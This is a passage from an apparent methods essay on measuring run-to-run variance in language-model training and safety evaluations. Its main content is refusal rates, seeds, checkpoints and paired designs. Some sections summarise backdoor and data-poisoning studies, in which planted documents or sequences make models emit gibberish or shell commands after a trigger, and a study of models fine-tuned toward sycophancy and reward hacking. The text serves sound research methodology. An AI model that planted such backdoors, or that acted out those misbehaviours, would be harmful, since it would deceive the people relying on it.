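The check that takes the least compute is to rerun the same prompts on the finished model. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, did this with four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered 876 harmful prompts 20 times, using five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls how random the choice of each word is). Another model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model tested, the 20 labels were not all the same. Larsen describes these as changes between refusal and compliance, but the count also includes changes to or from partial compliance.

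The 20 answers mix the effect of temperature with the effect of the seed. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely word, so the seed should make no difference, yet 5% to 12% of prompts received different labels over the five seeds. Larsen suggests GPU rounding differences as a possible cause. At temperature 1, the share was 13% to 24%. The share also depends on how many answers are drawn per prompt. If a model complies with a prompt one time in 20, five answers have a 23% chance of including both outcomes, and 20 answers have a 64% chance. Rates from studies that draw different numbers of answers therefore can't be compared directly.

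Many prompts can change labels while the overall refusal rate barely moves. At temperature 1, the five answers Larsen's Llama model gave to each prompt matched their most common label 92.6% of the time, so the variance of a single answer, scored as refusal or not, is at most about 0.074. Drawing one new answer to each of the 876 prompts would typically shift the overall refusal rate by no more than $\sqrt{0.074/876}$, or 0.9 percentage points. Label changes matter much more for a claim about one prompt, such as "the model refuses this request".

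Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt, because a single answer matched the verdict from many answers only 92.4% of the time when all temperatures were pooled. Three answers are enough to find the usual response, but they are a poor way to find rare failures. A prompt that causes a failure one time in 20 will cause none in three answers 86% of the time.

Extra answers also make it easy to compute an error bar that is too small. Answers to the same prompt resemble each other, so 20 answers to each of 100 prompts contain much less information about the model's average than single answers to 2,000 prompts. The remedy is a standard error clustered by prompt. If each of $n$ prompts has the same number of answers, $\bar{y}_j$ is the average score on prompt $j$ and $\bar{y}$ is the overall average, then

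$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} (\bar{y}_j - \bar{y})^2}{n(n-1)}}.$$

This is the ordinary standard error, computed from the $n$ prompt averages instead of from all the answers.

Suppose a model answers five prompts four times each and refuses 4, 4, 4, 3 and 0 times. Its overall refusal rate is 75%. Treating the 20 answers as independent gives a standard error of 10 points. The refusal rates for the five prompts are 100%, 100%, 100%, 75% and 0%, and the clustered formula gives 19 points. Asking each prompt another hundred times would hardly reduce the larger figure, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only five prompts.

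The same formula works for reworded prompts. A team can rephrase each request, change its format or reverse the order of the answer options, as Tice and colleagues did with their eight variations. The variants of one request then form one cluster. For a jailbreak test built from a few dozen templates, the template may be the right cluster, since a new test would use new templates as well as new requests.

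Having a second judge label the stored answers costs even less, because the model doesn't have to answer again. Larsen's two judges gave the same label to 89% of 35,040 answers. For the Llama model, one judge's labels varied between answers to the same prompt on 32% of prompts and the other's on 27%, so some of the apparent instability depends on the judge. Two judges can also agree on a wrong label, which only a comparison with human labels would reveal.

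All these checks concern $e$. They use one set of weights, so they contain no information about $a$ or $b$.

### Neighbouring checkpoints

Evaluating the last few checkpoints of a run needs no further training. If the score jumps up and down between them, the final score depends partly on when training happened to stop. Researchers sometimes use the size of these jumps as a stand-in for the variation between seeds.

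Scores usually still rise towards the end of a run, so that trend has to be removed before the variation between checkpoints is measured. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) reports a 1.6-billion-parameter model's scores on ten benchmarks after every tenth of its training on 160 billion tokens. The last five averages were 54.0, 54.3, 54.7, 55.0 and 55.7. A straight line fitted to them rises by 0.41 points per checkpoint, and the standard deviation around it is 0.13 points. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the last five scores were 62.1, 62.9, 62.8, 60.6 and 64.8, and the standard deviation around their fitted line is 1.7 points. This single run is enough to show that a two-point difference on CommonsenseQA would mean little.

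The scatter between checkpoints depends on the learning rate. Many training recipes reduce the learning rate towards zero, so the weights hardly change in the last steps. Checkpoints from those steps give similar results because they are almost the same model.

Even a well-measured scatter leaves out most of what differs between runs. All the checkpoints of one run share its initial weights and its early data, and so they share nearly all of $a$. If $\sigma_{\text{step}}$ is the scatter between checkpoints and the fluctuations are independent, the average of $m$ checkpoints has the variance

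$$\sigma_a^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{step}}^2}{m}.$$

In a hypothetical example where the run effect is 3 points and the scatter between checkpoints is 1 point, the average of ten checkpoints from one run typically lies 3.02 points from the recipe mean. A team that treated the checkpoints as ten independent models would report a standard error of about 0.3 points. The ten checkpoints provide about as much information about the recipe mean as 1.1 independent models.

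Statisticians call such data repeated measurements, as opposed to replicates. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, handle the distinction explicitly. They trained models without the training signal for a particular skill, such as responding to check in chess. They then restored the signal at different checkpoints and measured how much data each model needed to acquire the skill. Their main analysis includes 312 of these continuations, but they start from checkpoints of only 27 runs. Marosi and Antal count the training run as the unit of replication. Their statistical model can be written as

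$$y_{ij} = \alpha + \beta x_{ij} + u_i + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the logarithm of the data needed in continuation $j$ from run $i$, and $x_{ij}$ describes how far the model had progressed. The term $u_i$ is an offset that all continuations from run $i$ share. In other fits they use standard errors clustered by run, the formula above with runs in place of prompts. Neither method helps a team with one run, because the data can't separate a single offset $u_1$ from the general level $\alpha$.

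One of Marosi and Antal's experiments on small chess models shows how closely related a run's checkpoints are. They recorded the weight change that restored the missing skill at one checkpoint and added it to other checkpoints without further training. This raised the probability that the model gave to legal moves when in check from about 0.35 to 0.61 at later checkpoints of the same run, but gave no gain at checkpoints of a run with another seed.

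Base models haven't learned to refuse, so a team can use pretraining checkpoints in safety tests only after post-training each one. The team can evaluate checkpoints from the end of post-training directly, which shows how much the score fluctuates at that stage.

Checkpoints are more useful for stabilizing a score than for estimating its uncertainty. Averaging the last few checkpoints reduces the influence of the stopping point, as long as the team decides in advance how many to include.

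### New post-training seeds

For Chang and colleagues' models, repeating post-training on the same base model with a new seed took about 4% of the compute of a pretraining run. If all the resulting models answer the same prompts, the variance of their scores estimates $\sigma_b^2$ plus the noise from sampling the answers. The team can measure that noise separately and subtract it.

Close agreement between these models is weak evidence that a new pretraining run would give similar results, because they all share the same value of $a$. In the jailbreak study, the correlation was 0.984 between post-training seeds but 0.811 between pretraining runs. A team that checked only post-training seeds would have thought the pattern of weaknesses was almost fixed.

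Disagreement is much more informative because it sets a lower limit on the total variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports a gap of more than 7 points between fine-tuning seeds, which led the researchers to drop five conclusions they had already written down. The usual interval over 1,000 questions was only ±3.4 points. The lowest-scoring of the three models left out the requested answer line in 41% of its answers, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. At least part of its lower score may therefore reflect how it formatted its answers, which a team could examine without more training.

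Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread. The paper's 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Even when three seeds agree closely, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.5 points, the true standard deviation could be about 3 if the results follow a normal distribution.

A team also has to make sure that the seed changes what it is supposed to. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, Liu and Wu (2026) trained an extra layer for LLaVA-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. They used three seeds for each main configuration. The seed controlled the initial weights and dropout, but a configuration error kept it from reaching the data loader, which shuffles the training examples. All three runs received the examples in the same order, so the reported standard deviations leave out any effect of data order.

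Liu and Wu disclose the error, which affects some of their claims more than others. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, two versions of their method scored 64.7% and 63.5%, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2 points. The gap looks far too large to be chance, but different data orders might have produced larger deviations. The error matters less for their conclusion that a second fusion layer brings no real benefit. They already attribute its average gain of 0.18 points to noise, and more noise would strengthen that interpretation. They trained each of their 13-billion-parameter models once and refer readers to the smaller model's standard deviations, so any underestimate in those also affects the larger models' results.

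In pretraining, a seed that fails to reach the data loader might do little harm, since different initial weights alone seem to produce most of the spread. Fine-tuning is more vulnerable because, when a team updates all the weights of an existing model, there may be no random initial weights and the seed may change only the order of the examples. Chang and colleagues' post-training seed works this way. If it had not reached the data loader, their repeated models would have been nearly identical and $\sigma_b$ would have seemed close to zero. A team can catch the problem by saving the identifiers of the first few hundred examples in each run and comparing the lists.

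### Branches from a late checkpoint

A team can measure some of the variation from pretraining by returning to a saved checkpoint and repeating the last part of training with a new seed or new data. Gao and colleagues did this to support their single runs. Their method, MeCo, puts each document's web address before its text during the first 90% of pretraining and uses plain text for the rest. They write that high costs and limited resources allowed only one run per experiment, but that the variance should be low.

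Gao and colleagues' evidence comes from the ordinary model without web addresses. They took its checkpoint at 90% of training and completed the last 10% on three sets of data that shared no documents. One of these three branches is the original run. The full run took 1,536 H100 GPU-hours, so the two additional branches took about 307, a fifth of what a second full run would take.

| Benchmark | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Branch 3 | Standard deviation |
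|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 64.8 | 63.1 | 63.4 | 0.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 75.1 | 73.9 | 73.8 | 0.7 |
| Social IQA | 54.2 | 53.2 | 54.2 | 0.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 46.0 | 46.2 | 45.8 | 0.2 |
| Average of all ten | 55.7 | 55.5 | 55.6 | 0.1 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that the average is a stable measure. MeCo scored 56.7, a point above the original run, and that difference is ten times the standard deviation of the branches.

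That comparison makes the result look more certain than it is, because the three branches share nine tenths of their training. One can split the pretraining effect into two parts,

$$a = a_{\text{early}} + a_{\text{late}},$$

and the branches differ only in the second. The late part is also smaller than its share of the steps suggests. By the published schedule, the learning rate had already fallen to about 12% of its peak when the branches began. The last tenth of the steps accounts for only about 2% of the sum of all the learning rates. The weights had little opportunity to move apart.

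The branches also share the first 90% of training, the only stage in which MeCo and ordinary training treat the documents differently. Any effect of chance in that stage, on either model, remains in the one-point gap. Gao and colleagues also branched only the ordinary model.

Even if the three branches covered the whole run, they would be too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely. A standard deviation of 0.1 points estimated from three values has a 95% interval from about 0.05 to 0.6. A one-point gap between single runs would be unremarkable if the true standard deviation exceeded 0.36, which lies within that interval. Three values can also agree by luck. On OpenBookQA, the branches had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, but the original run's last five checkpoints scattered around their trend by 1.1. Gao and colleagues' stronger evidence for MeCo is its gains at four model sizes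 and on three corpora, because each of those comparisons involved new pretraining runs.

Late branches probably capture more of the full variation on some measurements than on others. In Madaan and colleagues' ten complete runs, the standard deviation was 0.87 points on ARC-Challenge, 0.39 on PIQA and 0.51 on Social IQA. In Gao and colleagues' branches, it was 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6. The models differ in size and data, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests late branches can reproduce a good part of the noise on ordinary benchmarks. That makes sense if most of the noise comes from near-ties between answers. Which jailbreaks work on a model seems to depend more on the whole pretraining run, so late branches are likely to miss more of that variation.

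Gao and colleagues used different documents in each branch, so they also captured some of the variation that comes from the choice of data. Repeating the run with a new seed on the same corpus would miss that variation.

A team can test how much variation its late branches miss by also branching earlier. Two branches from the halfway point take as much compute as one full run, so this is practical mainly for small models. If they differ clearly more than branches from the 90% checkpoint, training between the two checkpoints adds variation that the late branches miss. If the spreads are similar, the late branches are somewhat more credible, though the effect of the first half remains unknown. For a safety test, the team also has to post-train every branch. The variance between the finished models then includes $\sigma_b^2$, which the team can estimate by post-training one branch repeatedly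 and then subtract.

### Reruns with an unchanged seed

Some teams repeat a run with the same seed to check that the result is reproducible. If the software and hardware are fully deterministic, the second run produces exactly the same model, which doesn't show how much the result would vary with other seeds. Otherwise, rounding differences make the two runs diverge. These differences have little time to grow in a short post-training stage, so close agreement is expected even if a new seed would change the result.

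*Variance-Adaptive Muon* (Li, Fan and Li, 2026) reports this check for full pretraining runs. The paper proposes two variants of Muon, Muon-NSR and Muon-VS. Muon is an optimizer, the algorithm that decides how each training step changes the weights. Li, Fan and Li trained four models of 125 to 720 million parameters twice with each variant, using the same settings and nominally the same seed. The final losses in each pair of runs differed by 0.0001 to 0.0029. Together, the eight pairs give a standard deviation of about 0.0009 for a single run, so 95% of the differences between two such runs would be below about 0.0024.

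The advantage over ordinary Muon is larger than that, between 0.0070 and 0.0158 in the original runs on these four models. The ranking of the two variants is much less secure. On the 720-million-parameter model, Muon-NSR had the lower loss in the original runs (2.7916 against 2.7929) but the higher loss in the reruns (2.7945 against 2.7927). On the 210-million-parameter model, it had the lower loss in the original runs and tied in the reruns. These reruns used no new seeds, but they are enough to reject a ranking based on one run of each variant.

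Li and colleagues didn't measure the variation between seeds for their recipe, and it would be a mistake to use 0.0009 for it. This variation evidently depends on the recipe. Kim and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.0082 when they changed the seed, although they trained on far less data. In Hu, Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, three seeds differed by less than 0.003.

A full rerun costs the same whether or not the seed changes. A new seed is better for estimating run-to-run variation, because it produces a different run on any hardware. Reusing the original seed is useful for finding out whether the hardware or software introduces differences that the seed doesn't control.

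### Combining the checks

The variances that a team has measured add up to a lower bound on the variance of its score:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y) \ge \sigma_{\text{late}}^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}.$$

This assumes that the late part of pretraining varies independently of the early part. The team must also avoid counting a source of variation twice. If all the repeated models answer the same prompts, the spread between them leaves out most of the uncertainty about the choice of prompts, so the team has to use the clustered standard error to account for it.

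Suppose a team with 6,400 prompts finds standard deviations of 1 point from late branches, 1 point from post-training and 0.5 points from evaluation. The total standard deviation is then at least $\sqrt{1+1+0.25}$, or 1.5 points, so two single runs of one recipe could easily differ by 4.2 points. The team would know, without a second pretraining run, that a reported gain of 4 points is unremarkable. A gain of 8 points would exceed that range. But if the whole pretraining effect were 3 points instead of the 1 point found with late branches, differences of up to 8.9 points would be unremarkable, including the 8-point gain.

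The table lists the checks in order of the compute they require. The GPU-hours are approximate and based on Chang and colleagues' figures for a 1-billion-parameter model. They include post-training and evaluation where a safety test needs them.

| Check | GPU-hours per repeat | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second judge on stored answers | under 2 | Part of the judging error in $e$ | Errors that both judges make; $a$ and $b$ |
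| Repeated answers to the same prompts | 2 | Sampling noise in $e$ | Choice of prompts; $a$ and $b$ |
| Reworded prompts, clustered by request | 2 | Effect of wording; with clustering, also the choice of requests | Systematic judging errors; $a$ and $b$ |
| Neighbouring checkpoints from post-training | 2 | Dependence on the stopping point | $a$ and most of $b$ |
| Post-training again, same seed | 32 | Rounding differences in post-training | $a$ and most of $b$ |
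| Post-training again, new seed | 32 | $b$, if the seed reaches the data loader | $a$ |
| Branch from 90% of pretraining | 107 | Late part of $a$, plus $b$ | Early part of $a$ |
| Full pretraining again, same seed | 777 | Differences that the hardware introduces, which can be large or zero | Effects of new initial weights and data order |

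## Choosing which runs to repeat

Only new full runs can sample the variation that arises early in pretraining. A team that can afford a few has to decide which conditions to repeat and how many times.

### What two, three or five runs can measure

Suppose a team trains one recipe $m$ times and the scores have mean $\bar{x}$ and sample standard deviation $s$. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the recipe's true mean score is $\bar{x} \pm t\,s/\sqrt{m}$. The multiplier $t$ grows quickly as $m$ shrinks.

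| Runs | 95% interval for the mean | If $s$ is 3 points | 95% range for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±9.0 $s$ | ±27 points | 0.45 to 32 times $s$ |
| 3 | ±2.5 $s$ | ±7.5 points | 0.52 to 6.3 times $s$ |
| 5 | ±1.2 $s$ | ±3.7 points | 0.60 to 2.9 times $s$ |
| 8 | ±0.8 $s$ | ±2.5 points | 0.66 to 2.0 times $s$ |

Adding a third run narrows the confidence interval more than adding the next five does. Two runs can still show that a result differs by 20 points between runs, but a confidence interval computed from them is nearly useless. With three runs, researchers can detect severe instability if it is common, but they can measure little else.

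Papers with three seeds often plot the average with a band from the lowest to the highest run. A fourth run would fall inside this band only half the time, even though the band looks like a confidence interval. The new run is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth among the four, and it falls outside the band if it ranks first or fourth.

### Three seeds for every condition

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) repeated every configuration the same number of times. They pretrained 72 models, using three seeds for each of 24 configurations, which differed in model size (600 million to 13 billion parameters), amount of clean text and number of planted documents. The planted documents were meant to create a backdoor that made a model write gibberish after a trigger. An attack counted as a success if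 perplexity rose by more than 50. With 250 planted documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while with 100 they saw no successful attack.

Each number of planted documents appears in eight configurations with three runs each, so 24 models trained on 250 planted documents and 24 trained on 100. Three runs alone would be weak evidence for either result, but when one group succeeds throughout and the other fails throughout, the difference is clear without a precise standard deviation.

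Souly and colleagues' main claim, that the number of documents needed hardly depends on model size, is harder to support with three seeds. They point out that the bands for different sizes overlap during training. Two bands of three runs overlap 90% of the time if the recipes are identical, but they also overlap about three quarters of the time if the true means differ by one standard deviation. The successes and failures at each document count are better evidence. If every model size needs more than 100 documents and at most 250, the requirement varies by no more than a factor of 2.5, while the amount of clean text grew more than twentyfold.

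Equal numbers of seeds can use very different amounts of compute. If compute grows with parameters times tokens, the nine 13-billion-parameter models used about 72% of the total and the 27 smallest models about half a percent. Extra seeds for the smallest models at 150 or 200 documents would have added almost no compute and would have narrowed down the threshold, at least at that size.

### Repeating only some conditions

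Hu and colleagues repeated only the models with the largest share of planted documents, so their conclusions have unequal support:

| Conclusion of the backdoor study | Runs behind it |
|---|---|
| The backdoor survives clean post-training | Three per configuration |
| Attack success grows with model size | Three per size |
| One design of planted documents works better than the other | Three per design |
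| A share of 0.0005% still leaves a backdoor | One |
| Clean models never issue the command | One per size |
| Planted documents do not reduce capability | Several poisoned models per size, but one clean one |

The capability result would benefit most from another run. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models with planted documents averaged 58.5% on ordinary benchmarks, and the clean model scored 58.3%. The first figure is the average of 12 models (two triggers, two designs and three seeds). If a single run has the standard deviation $\sigma$, and trigger and design make no difference, the typical error of the comparison is $\sigma\sqrt{1/12 + 1}$, or 1.04$\sigma$. Twelve more models with planted documents would reduce it to 1.02$\sigma$, while a second clean model would reduce it to 0.76$\sigma$.

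After post-training, the poisoned models got the first word of a shell command right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. The planted documents are unlikely to have made the models better at this, so the gap is probably noise, and noise of that size could also hide a real loss. With $k$ equally important comparisons against one baseline, the best split gives the baseline about $\sqrt{k}$ times as many runs as each other condition.

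*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* repeated one configuration from a large grid of model sizes and text corpora. It chose the 3-billion-parameter model trained on the Marin corpus because the paper's conclusions relied most on that case. The four extra seeds, two with the artificial warm-up and two without, took 84 billion tokens, about 8% of what the other experiments at that size had used.

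This configuration also had the largest gain at its size, so the original result could have been partly luck. The new seeds alone give a fairer estimate, and their gains were almost the same as the original, so luck contributed little.

Repeating an unexpected result might have taught the researchers more. On another corpus, OLMo3, the warm-up brought no gain at 3 billion parameters and lowered the average by 0.5 points at 1 billion. The researchers tried to explain this by the mix of web text and mathematics but could not. If results vary as little between seeds on OLMo3 as on Marin, chance can't explain the missing gain. But the gain at 3 billion parameters varied more than twice as much between checkpoints on OLMo3 as on Marin, so Marin may be a poor guide to how much OLMo3 results vary between seeds. Repeating the OLMo3 runs would have helped to show whether the missing gain was due to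 chance.

Lelle used a first round of single runs to decide where to do more. Lelle then did 30 further runs, three at each of ten doses, all in the range where attack success had jumped. Extra seeds are most useful where the outcome is in doubt, and at 50 examples the extra runs would probably all have shown near-complete success.

Spreading repeats over neighbouring doses also gives a better estimate of the noise, if the researcher combines them. If the spread is assumed to be the same at every dose, Lelle's 30 adapters give a standard deviation of 12 points, with a 95% interval from 9 to 17. Lelle instead considers each of the ten doses separately and describes a zone of high variance from 18 to 22 examples. The largest estimated variance is 82 times the smallest, but with ten groups of three runs, this ratio would exceed 550 in 5% of cases even if the true spread were constant. Combining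 the doses into two groups gives stronger evidence for the zone. The standard deviation is 16 points for the five doses inside it and 7 for the other five, though Lelle drew the boundaries after seeing the results.

Lelle attributes the high variance to the choice of tampered examples. But the seed that determined this choice also set the adapter's initial weights and the order of the data, so this design can't show which of the three was responsible. Repeating some runs with the same examples but different seeds for the rest would have separated the effect of the examples from that of the other two.

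### Counting how often the effect has the same sign

Some effects vary so much that their average means little. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied methods that train a model to agree with its own answers to related inputs. They first fine-tuned open models to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied seven of these methods and measured whether misbehaviour grew or shrank. They used five seeds for models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, but only one at 70 billion because of the compute required. Standard deviations often exceeded the average effects, so their main measure was the share of runs in which misbehaviour fell. Sycophancy (confirming a user's wrong answer) fell in 25% of 174 runs, and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) fell in 63% of 175.

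Counting signs doesn't require an estimate of the standard deviation, and one extreme run can't dominate the result. But a drop of 0.1 points counts as much as a drop of 50, and the method needs more runs than most teams can afford for one configuration. If training has no effect, the scores from three seeds all move in the same direction one time in four, and those from five seeds one time in 16. This probability first falls below 5% at six seeds.

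Africa and Mani get a large sample by pooling runs across models, methods and seeds. Their 174 sycophancy runs come from applying different methods to the same 27 fine-tuned models, so the runs aren't independent, and a test that treats them as independent overstates the evidence. The conclusion doesn't depend on this pooling. One method, applied once to each of the 27 models, reduced sycophancy in only 15% of them, which would be very unlikely if increases and reductions were equally common.

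Pooling also mixes differences between seeds with differences between models. When Africa and Mani compared two Llama base models with their instruction-tuned versions, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base models and fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned ones. Running more seeds would not remove this difference. Sign agreement is easier to interpret when a paper reports it separately for each model, for example as "four of five seeds".

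### Repeating small models instead

If compute is estimated as parameters times tokens, one of Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter runs took as much compute as about 470 standard runs of their smallest model. A team can therefore repeat a small version of its experiment many times and use the spread in results to estimate the spread for the large version. This works only if the large model behaves similarly to the small one.

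Lelle's adapters suggest that the number of tampered examples at which results are noisy can change with model size. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 5 tampered examples had no effect and 20 gave an unstable result. On a 7-billion-parameter model, 5 examples gave 58% attack success and 15 gave nearly complete success. Repeating the small-model runs would have suggested that results were stable at 5 examples and noisy at 20, but the large model probably had the opposite pattern.

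Africa and Mani found that some effects even changed direction at 70 billion parameters, where the methods tended to increase reward hacking after mostly reducing it in smaller models. They call the finding exploratory. It rests on two fine-tuned models for each kind of misbehaviour, with one seed each, and applying five methods to the same two models doesn't make up for having so few. We can't use the seeds at 7 to 20 billion parameters to estimate the missing error bar, because that would assume that size makes no difference, which is the point in question.

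Repeated runs of small models are still useful because they expose software errors and common failures, and show which measurements are noisy. If the spread between runs stays about the same across several small sizes, it is a reasonable estimate for a somewhat larger model. A team that claims large models behave differently should repeat its runs at the large size.

### Paired runs

A team can also try to make each comparison less noisy. In paired runs, the two conditions share a seed and data order and differ only in the intervention. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the scores of the two models, the variance of their difference is

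$$\operatorname{Var}(y_1 - y_2) = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\operatorname{Cov}(y_1, y_2).$$

If two paired runs have equal variances $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of their difference is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. Pairing halves this variance at $\rho = 0.5$, has no effect at $\rho = 0$, and increases it when $\rho$ is negative.

A study can use a paired test without pairing its training runs. In *Poisoning the Genome*, Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) trained language models on DNA sequences, with planted sequences in some models' training data, and used a test that pairs the scores of a poisoned and a clean model on the same prompt. For five of six combinations of model and trigger, the $p$-value on 50 prompts containing the trigger was $1.78 \times 10^{-15}$. This is $2/2^{50}$, the smallest value the test can give with 50 prompts, and it means that the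 score moved in the same direction on every prompt. It would be the same however much training runs vary. The conclusion is still safe because the effect is so large. In one of the two model types, perplexity fell from above 3 to almost exactly 1, the lowest possible value.

In the remaining combination, the backdoor never worked, yet the two models differed on prompts without the trigger ($p = 0.004$). Any two separately trained models could differ in this way, and the test can detect such differences. Koilakos and colleagues suggest that the backdoor failed because the trigger ends in a very common piece of DNA. That may be right, but a test across prompts can't rule out an unlucky training run.

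Pairing reduces noise only if the paired runs stay similar enough during training. The three seeds of the pre-pretraining study allow a small test of this, because each seed's runs with and without the warm-up differ only in their starting weights. The table compares the spread of the three differences between paired runs with the spread expected if those runs were unrelated.

| Measure | Expected if partners are unrelated | Observed |
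|---|---|---|
| Average of ten benchmarks | 0.31 points | 0.12 points |
| Grammar test (BLiMP) | 1.65 points | 0.61 points |
| Loss on repeating a list from earlier in the text | 0.034 | 0.044 |

Pairing seems to have helped on two measures and hurt on the third, but three pairs are far too few to establish this. With only three pairs, a correlation has to exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant.

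Speck and Shepard (2026) designed the pairs in *Learned, Then Lost* much more carefully. They pretrained 32 language models with 124 million parameters, using eight seeds under each of four conditions. In three conditions, they replaced one of the 256 text sequences in the batch at step 200 of 9,536. In the fourth, they left the batch unchanged. Models with the same seed had bit-identical weights until step 200, and training was deterministic afterwards, so only the replaced text could make a pair diverge.

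At step 200, before any update on the new text, two of the conditions differed in loss by only 0.0002, but this was 14 times the standard error because the paired models still had the same weights and there was almost no noise. This shows how precise perfect pairing can be, but it is not evidence about trained models. Fifty steps later, models that had seen a given passage predicted it better than their partners in all eight seeds, by about 0.04 in loss. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference.

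The paired comparisons had also become much less precise by then. The reported statistics imply that the paired differences had a standard deviation of about 0.01 for both test passages after fifty steps, but about 0.02 for one passage and 0.07 for the other at the end. Changing one sequence in one batch was enough to make the paired runs diverge on this measure.

The partners remained related by other measures. Their final weights were 44% as far apart as those of models with different seeds. The loss along the straight line between two partners' weights rose only 3% as much as it did between models with different seeds, which suggests that the partners still worked in much the same way. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, even reruns with the same seed and data ended almost as far apart as runs with different seeds.

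The timing may explain part of the difference. Speck and Shepard's partners separated after 200 steps and were not disturbed again, while Chang and colleagues' runs diverged from the first step. Speck and Shepard also cite work by Kwok and colleagues in which small changes to the weights mattered most early in training. An intervention such as filtering the corpus changes the batches at every step from the start, so its pairs should be closer to Chang and colleagues' case. In that case, a shared seed does little to keep the partners correlated. Partners that branch from the same trained checkpoint, as in Sellam and colleagues' paired design, are much more likely to stay correlated.

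### Six runs and two conditions

Suppose the team comparing filtered with unfiltered text can pay for six pretraining runs. Chang and colleagues' results suggest standard deviations of about 2.7 points for the pretraining run and 2.1 for post-training, which combine to 3.4 points per model. The table leaves out evaluation noise and assumes that the team's estimate of the spread is correct.

| Design | Typical error of the difference | 95% interval |
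|---|---|---|
| Five runs of one condition, one of the other | 3.7 points | ±10.4 points |
| Four and two | 3.0 | ±8.2 |
| Three and three | 2.8 | ±7.8 |
| Three pairs, correlation 0 | 2.8 | ±12.0 |
| Three pairs, correlation 0.5 | 2.0 | ±8.5 |
| Three pairs, correlation 0.8 | 1.2 | ±5.4 |
| Three and three, each base model post-trained three times | 2.4 | ±6.7 |

An equal split is best, though four and two is nearly as good if the team also needs a reliable baseline for other comparisons. The paired analysis estimates the spread from three differences instead of six scores, which raises the multiplier from 2.8 to 4.3, so it gives a narrower interval only if the correlation exceeds about 0.6. Nobody has shown a correlation that high for an intervention that changes the whole corpus. The team can still use matching seeds, which take no extra compute, but it should commit to the unpaired analysis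 before it sees the results, because choosing whichever interval is narrower would produce too many false findings.

The best addition to the three-and-three design is more post-training runs. By Chang and colleagues' figures, twelve more runs, two for each base model, take about half the compute of one pretraining run. They narrow the interval to ±6.7 points, about as much as a seventh pretraining run would. The team has to average each base model's three scores first, then compare the three averages from one group with the three from the other.

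With one post-training run per base model, the three-and-three design would detect a true difference of about 10 points 80% of the time. To detect the 4-point difference in the opening example as reliably, the team would need about 13 pretraining runs per condition. With six runs in total, it can rule out a very large effect of the filter in either direction, but it probably can't determine whether the 4-point difference is real.

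## Many experiments inside one training run

A team that can't afford enough training runs can sometimes replicate smaller units within one run. It collects several thousand short texts, flips a coin to decide whether each one goes into the training data, trains one model, and compares how the model handles the included and excluded texts. The unit of replication is then the text, so a single run contains thousands of repeats.

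This design also removes part of the variation between runs. If a pretraining run happens to produce a generally better model (the term $a$ in the equation for a model's score), the scores of both groups rise, and their difference stays about the same. But runs can also differ in how strongly they respond to an included text. The measured difference $d$ is therefore

$$d = \tau + u + e,$$

where $\tau$ is the average effect over all runs of the recipe, $u$ is this run's deviation from that average, and $e$ is the chance variation between texts. More texts reduce $e$ but not $u$, which only further runs can average out.

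### Ten experiments on 210 billion tokens

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens and built ten experiments into the run. Together, the experiments altered 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the data. The run took 15 days on eight H100 GPUs, or about 2,900 GPU-hours. Ten separate runs would have taken ten times as much compute. The original OLMo-2-1B served as the control because it started from the same weights and was trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the experiments. Bordt and Pawelczyk also trained models with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters on the altered data.

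Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies of test questions leaking into training data, memorization of inserted strings, verbatim completion of unseen texts, poisoning, and forgetting. All five reproduced the main findings. Three other experiments were new, and the paper reports no evaluation results for the remaining two.

The experiment on leaked test questions shows the strength of the design. Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted 8,000 benchmark questions with their answers four times each and 2,000 questions 144 times each, and held out another 10,000. The model's advantage on the leaked questions was about 1 point after four repetitions and 19 points after 144. With groups this large, the 95% interval over questions is at most ±1.5 points for the 1-point advantage and ±2.4 for the 19-point advantage. For this model, chance could explain the smaller advantage but not the larger one.

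This only works if the groups are comparable. Among questions inserted only early in training, the effect of leaking was still significant at the end for those repeated the fewest and the most times, but not for those in between. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that the groups of questions differed systematically. Assigning each question by coin flip rules out systematic differences, and the interval accounts for differences due to chance.

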